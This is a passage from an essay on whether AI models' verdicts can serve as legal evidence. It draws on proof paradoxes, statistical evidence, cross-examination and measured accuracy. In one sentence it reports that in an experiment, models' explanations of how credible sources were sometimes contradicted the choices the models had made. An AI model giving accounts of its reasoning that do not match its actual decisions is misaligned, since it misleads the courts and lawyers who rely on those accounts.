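| Neighbour and independent phone record | 4 to 1 | 80% |
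| Neighbour and model, counted correctly | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Neighbour and model, wrongly counted as independent | 4 to 1 | 80% |

A judge who repeated the mistake with a second model would reach 94%, and with a third 98%, though the neighbour's testimony would still be the only evidence.

Trials have gone wrong by treating related facts as independent. In California, a jury convicted Janet and Malcolm Collins of robbery after a mathematician multiplied the estimated frequencies of six features, including a beard, a moustache and a yellow convertible, to estimate that only one couple in 12 million would have them all. The state's supreme court reversed the conviction in 1968, partly because features such as beards and moustaches often occur together.

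Sally Clark was tried in Britain for murdering her two sons. The paediatrician Roy Meadow testified that the chance of a sudden infant death in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543, and he squared this to get 1 in 73 million for two deaths. But genes or surroundings shared by two brothers could make a second natural death much more likely than his calculation assumed. The jury convicted Clark, and an appeal court later overturned the verdict.

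A model can add something if it uses knowledge from outside the file, such as research on how often people misidentify faces at night. Its answer may also point out that the neighbour's window faces away from the street. The court can then examine the research or the window directly, and both parties can respond. Once that has happened, the model's verdict adds no further weight. Similarly, if twelve jurors believe the neighbour, their belief is not additional evidence that the neighbour is right.

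### The gatecrasher and the blue bus

Cohen (1977), in *The Probable and the Provable*, imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can testify about who climbed over the fence. The organisers sue one spectator for the price of admission. The probability that this person didn't pay is 0.501, so they apparently meet the civil standard of proof. They could sue everyone else on the same evidence and collect 1,000 admission fees, although 499 people had already paid. Cohen thought this absurd result showed that legal proof can't rest on mathematical probability alone.

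A real case raised a similar problem. In 1941 a bus forced Betty Smith's car into a parked car in Winthrop, Massachusetts, and drove on. Only Rapid Transit had a bus line on that street, so the bus was probably theirs. The state's highest court ruled that "mathematical chances" somewhat in her favour were not enough, as the philosopher Martin Smith recounts in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*.

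Courts accept witnesses whose reliability is no higher than such figures. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two cases against a Blue Bus Company. In one, a witness who is about 70% reliable identifies the bus involved as the company's. In the other, the only evidence is that the company owns 70% of the local buses. The risk of error is the same, but courts will typically find against the company only in the first case. Philosophers have proposed several explanations, which have different implications for a model's verdict.

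**Causal connection.** Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, considers a taxi that forces a driver off the road in a town where Red Cab runs six of every ten taxis. If a witness reports that the taxi looked red, its being red would explain the report. If Red Cab had given its drivers a drunken party that evening, the party would explain the accident. Red Cab's share of the town's taxis neither explains the accident nor is explained by the taxi's colour. Thomson doesn't object to all statistical evidence, since in a discrimination case an employer's intention to discriminate could explain both the make-up of its workforce and its refusal to hire the plaintiff. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, she also suggests that individualised evidence offers a kind of "guarantee" that a verdict is not correct merely by luck.

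On this account, ChatGPT's answer about dogs in hot cars is like the six-in-ten figure, because it came from what people had written about other cars. A verdict based on a photograph of Ross's car would be different, because the car's actual position would partly explain the verdict. But that causal connection would come from the photograph, which the court could examine itself.

Enoch and colleagues call a belief sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it if it had been false. Someone with a one-in-a-million lottery ticket doesn't know from the odds alone that it has lost, but they do know once they read the results in a newspaper, even though newspapers occasionally make mistakes. If the ticket had won, the odds would have been the same, but the newspaper would probably have printed its number. Similarly, if another company's bus had caused the accident, Blue Bus would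 still have owned 70% of the buses, but the witness would probably not have named it.

If Ross's car had stayed cool, Deahl could have asked ChatGPT the same question and would have received much the same answer. A thermometer reading from inside the car might have changed that answer. Altering a document and running the model again would show whether its verdict depends on the document, but not whether the document reflects what happened.

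Enoch and colleagues base their legal argument on incentives, and don't think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. If a court will convict John because nearly everyone at the stadium is a gatecrasher, he has little reason to buy a ticket, since it will convict him either way. A court that convicted dog owners on a model's general answer would similarly give them little reason to park in the shade or open the windows. Enoch and colleagues accept that incentives are often more complicated. For example, someone who knows that no crime will happen unless they commit it can avoid being convicted on statistics by obeying the law.

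Smith objects that a court often can't tell whether evidence is sensitive. A witness with a secret grudge might have blamed Blue Bus whatever she saw, but a court that didn't know about the grudge could still properly accept her testimony. He instead proposes asking whether the evidence gives the verdict normic support. Evidence gives a claim normic support if, given that evidence, the claim would require more explanation if it were false than if it were true.

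In Smith's example, people carry 100 televisions out of a shop during a riot, and one of them has paid. The police catch Joe with a television. If he is innocent, he is the one who paid, and nothing more needs explaining. Suppose instead that an eyewitness says she saw him steal it. If he is innocent, there must be some explanation for her false testimony, such as a lie or a mistake.

A model's general answer about hot cars lacks normic support, because some cars stay cooler than others. It is less clear whether a model's report of a clear video has normic support. If the report is wrong, one person might look for a cause, while another might say that models sometimes misread videos. A published error rate doesn't settle this. Smith argues that testimony would not become purely statistical if researchers measured its error rate, and the same should be true of a model's report of what a video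 shows.

All three accounts remain contested. Blome-Tillmann, in *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox*, offers a counterexample to normic support. Smith thinks a DNA match found only by searching a database may fail his test. Di Bello, in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support*, replies that if such a match fails, virtually no evidence used at trial can pass. Michael Pardo has proposed a rival condition called safety, and Enoch and Spectre (2019), in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, question its value. But all three accounts count against treating a chatbot's general answer as proof, because the answer has no causal link to the event, would have been the same had the claim been false, and could be wrong without any special explanation.

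A simpler explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Kaye and Nance, is that a case built only on statistics has suspiciously little evidence. If a prosecutor offered a chatbot's answer about heatstroke, the court could ask why no vet had testified. This explanation works less well for the rodeo, where no better evidence exists.

### Questioning a witness and questioning a model

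Cross-examination can bring out facts that aren't in the file. The neighbour might admit that she wasn't wearing her glasses, or that the defendant's cousin often visits the street. Questions can also strengthen testimony. Deahl suspected that Ross's lawyer hadn't challenged the animal control officer's warning because such an experienced officer could easily have defended it.

| What a lawyer wants to know | Witness | Model |
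|---|---|---|
| Could the source observe the event? | Ask about distance, light and eyesight | It observed nothing; ask what material it received |
| Is the source biased? | Ask about money, friendships and grudges | Swap the parties' names or roles and run it again |
| Is the account consistent? | Compare it with earlier statements | Repeat and reword the question |
| What is the conclusion based on? | Ask how the witness knows | Remove a document and run it again |
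| Is there more to learn about the event? | Ask, and the witness may remember something | Find another document or witness |

Some of these tests work better on a model than on a person, because lawyers can ask it the same question a thousand times, or change one fact and keep everything else the same. To do so they need the exact model, prompt and settings, which the company in the Dutch contract dispute did not provide. But lawyers won't learn about the cousin by testing the model if the file doesn't mention him. The model's explanation of its verdict is also newly generated text. In the experiment with conflicting sources, what models said about the sources' credibility sometimes contradicted the choices they had made.

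The right to challenge evidence may matter even when it doesn't improve accuracy. *The Incompatibility of Due Process and Naked Statistical Evidence* (2015) argues that liability based only on numbers can offend deep-rooted ideas of fairness, especially if the numbers don't form a coherent account of what happened. A defendant who learns that a neighbour saw him can explain where he was, but if he learns only that a model rates his guilt at 97%, he has no account of events to dispute.

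This argument doesn't require cross-examination in every case. Courts accept weather records without it because the parties can check them in other ways. Cross-examination may also improve accuracy less than lawyers hope, since it hardly affected the human jurors in the firearm experiment. The parties need a real chance to find and correct mistakes. For a model, that would mean access to its inputs, time to run their own tests, and someone able to explain the results.

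### The case for accuracy

Judges and jurors also make mistakes and rely on beliefs that nobody has tested. Courts rarely measure how often they are wrong, and a lawyer can't cross-examine a juror about hot cars, for example. Deahl wrote that fact-finders are not "tabula rasa bots", meaning that they may use what they already know about the world.

In *Leonard v. PepsiCo*, which Arbel discusses, a judge had to decide how people would understand a television advertisement that offered a fighter jet for Pepsi points. She concluded that "no reasonable, objective person" would have taken it as a real offer, and dismissed the claim. According to Arbel, she had no good legal tools for finding out how the teenagers targeted by the advertisement would have understood it. If courts can rely on untested human intuition, it seems inconsistent to reject the answer of a model whose error rate researchers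 have measured.

Shaviro's *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice* makes a similar point using a version of the well-known prison-riot example, in which the statistical evidence leaves an acknowledged 4% chance that the defendant is innocent. Eyewitness testimony may leave a larger chance of innocence, but nobody can calculate it, so it attracts less attention. Shaviro doubts that this difference in visibility can support a strong moral distinction between the two kinds of evidence, but accepts that the intuition behind the distinction is hard to shake.

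Enoch and colleagues ask readers to choose a criminal justice system for their children. System A convicts only on evidence that meets a philosophical standard such as knowledge. System B does not require this, but it convicts fewer innocent people. Enoch and colleagues would choose B, and they consider the preference for A a kind of fetishism.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that judges wrongly convict 3% of innocent defendants and a model would wrongly convict 1%, while both convict the guilty equally often. Keeping the judges would then mean 20 more wrongful convictions for every 1,000 innocent people tried. Those convictions would be hard to justify to the people convicted on the grounds that the model's verdicts lacked normic support.

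Some courts already accept largely statistical proof when the numbers are extreme. A Missouri appeals judge wrote that DNA evidence is enough for a guilty verdict if the chance that the DNA came from someone else is one in a quintillion and the sample is inconsistent with casual contact. The objection that a probability threshold would be arbitrary is weak. *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* points out that every standard has a sharp cut-off somewhere, since a small change in the evidence can turn an unreasonable doubt into a reasonable one.

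The accuracy argument is strong, but none of the experiments on testimony and case files compared models with judges on whole disputed cases in which the truth was known. A measured error rate may also stop applying once courts adopt the model, because lawyers would learn which wording makes it more likely to rate a statement as true and would draft witness statements that way. If all courts used the same model, they might all repeat the same mistake, whereas different judges sometimes make different mistakes.

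As with the witnesses flagged by a lie detector, an error rate is not the probability that a particular verdict is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a blood test that wrongly matches 5% of people who are not the source of a sample. If there was a 1% chance before the test that the defendant was the source, a match raises it to 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99), or about 17%. Someone still has to estimate the initial 1% from the other evidence.

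If researchers showed that a model made fewer mistakes than judges on disputed facts, even with lawyers on both sides trying to mislead it, the arguments about selection and generalisation would be much weaker. Counting the same evidence twice would still be an error, but a court could avoid it by using the model's verdict instead of its own assessment of that evidence. Courts would then need a strong reason to keep a less accurate method. The right to respond might still justify some loss of accuracy, but probably not twenty wrongful convictions per thousand.

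### Uses that don't need the verdict

A model is safer when it directs people to something they can check. If it suggests a contradiction that isn't there, a lawyer loses a few minutes. The greater danger is that it misses a real one, so tests should count omissions as well as false alarms. Taranukhin and Shwartz warn that automated judges of legal answers share the faults they are meant to detect, so people should also confirm the important results.

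- **Finding contradictions in a file.** The model lists conflicting passages with their page numbers. Researchers could plant known contradictions in closed case files and compare how many the model and experienced lawyers find in the same time. They should report the results separately for each side's witnesses, because a tool that mainly finds faults in defence statements would favour the prosecution.
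- **Suggesting questions for a witness.** The witness's answer becomes the evidence, and both sides hear it. Mock trials about a secretly recorded event could show whether the extra questions lead to more accurate verdicts. Lawyers should also check whether the questions assume facts that nobody has proved.
- **Looking for exceptions to a generalisation.** Asked what could keep a parked car cool, a model might mention shade, wind and open windows. Vets and engineers could make their own lists for a range of cases, and researchers could count the important exceptions that the model left out.
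- **Finding sources for general facts.** The judge can show the parties the page that the model finds. Tests should check whether the page exists, supports the figure and covers the right date.
- **Checking a judge's sense of what people consider reasonable.** Because the models in Arbel's tests exaggerated how much each factor matters, they are better suited to suggesting overlooked factors than to weighing them. Researchers should compare their answers with new surveys, using stories that the models can't have seen in training.
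- **Drafting a summary of the facts.** Judge Howard suggested in *Ross* that a secure tool could draft this part of a decision from the record, perhaps after a judge described the "types of facts or story that is desired". This is the riskiest of these uses, because a judge who chooses the story first may never see the evidence against it. Lawyers from both sides could list the important facts in a set of closed cases, and researchers could count how many disappear from the draft when the judge asks for the opposite story.
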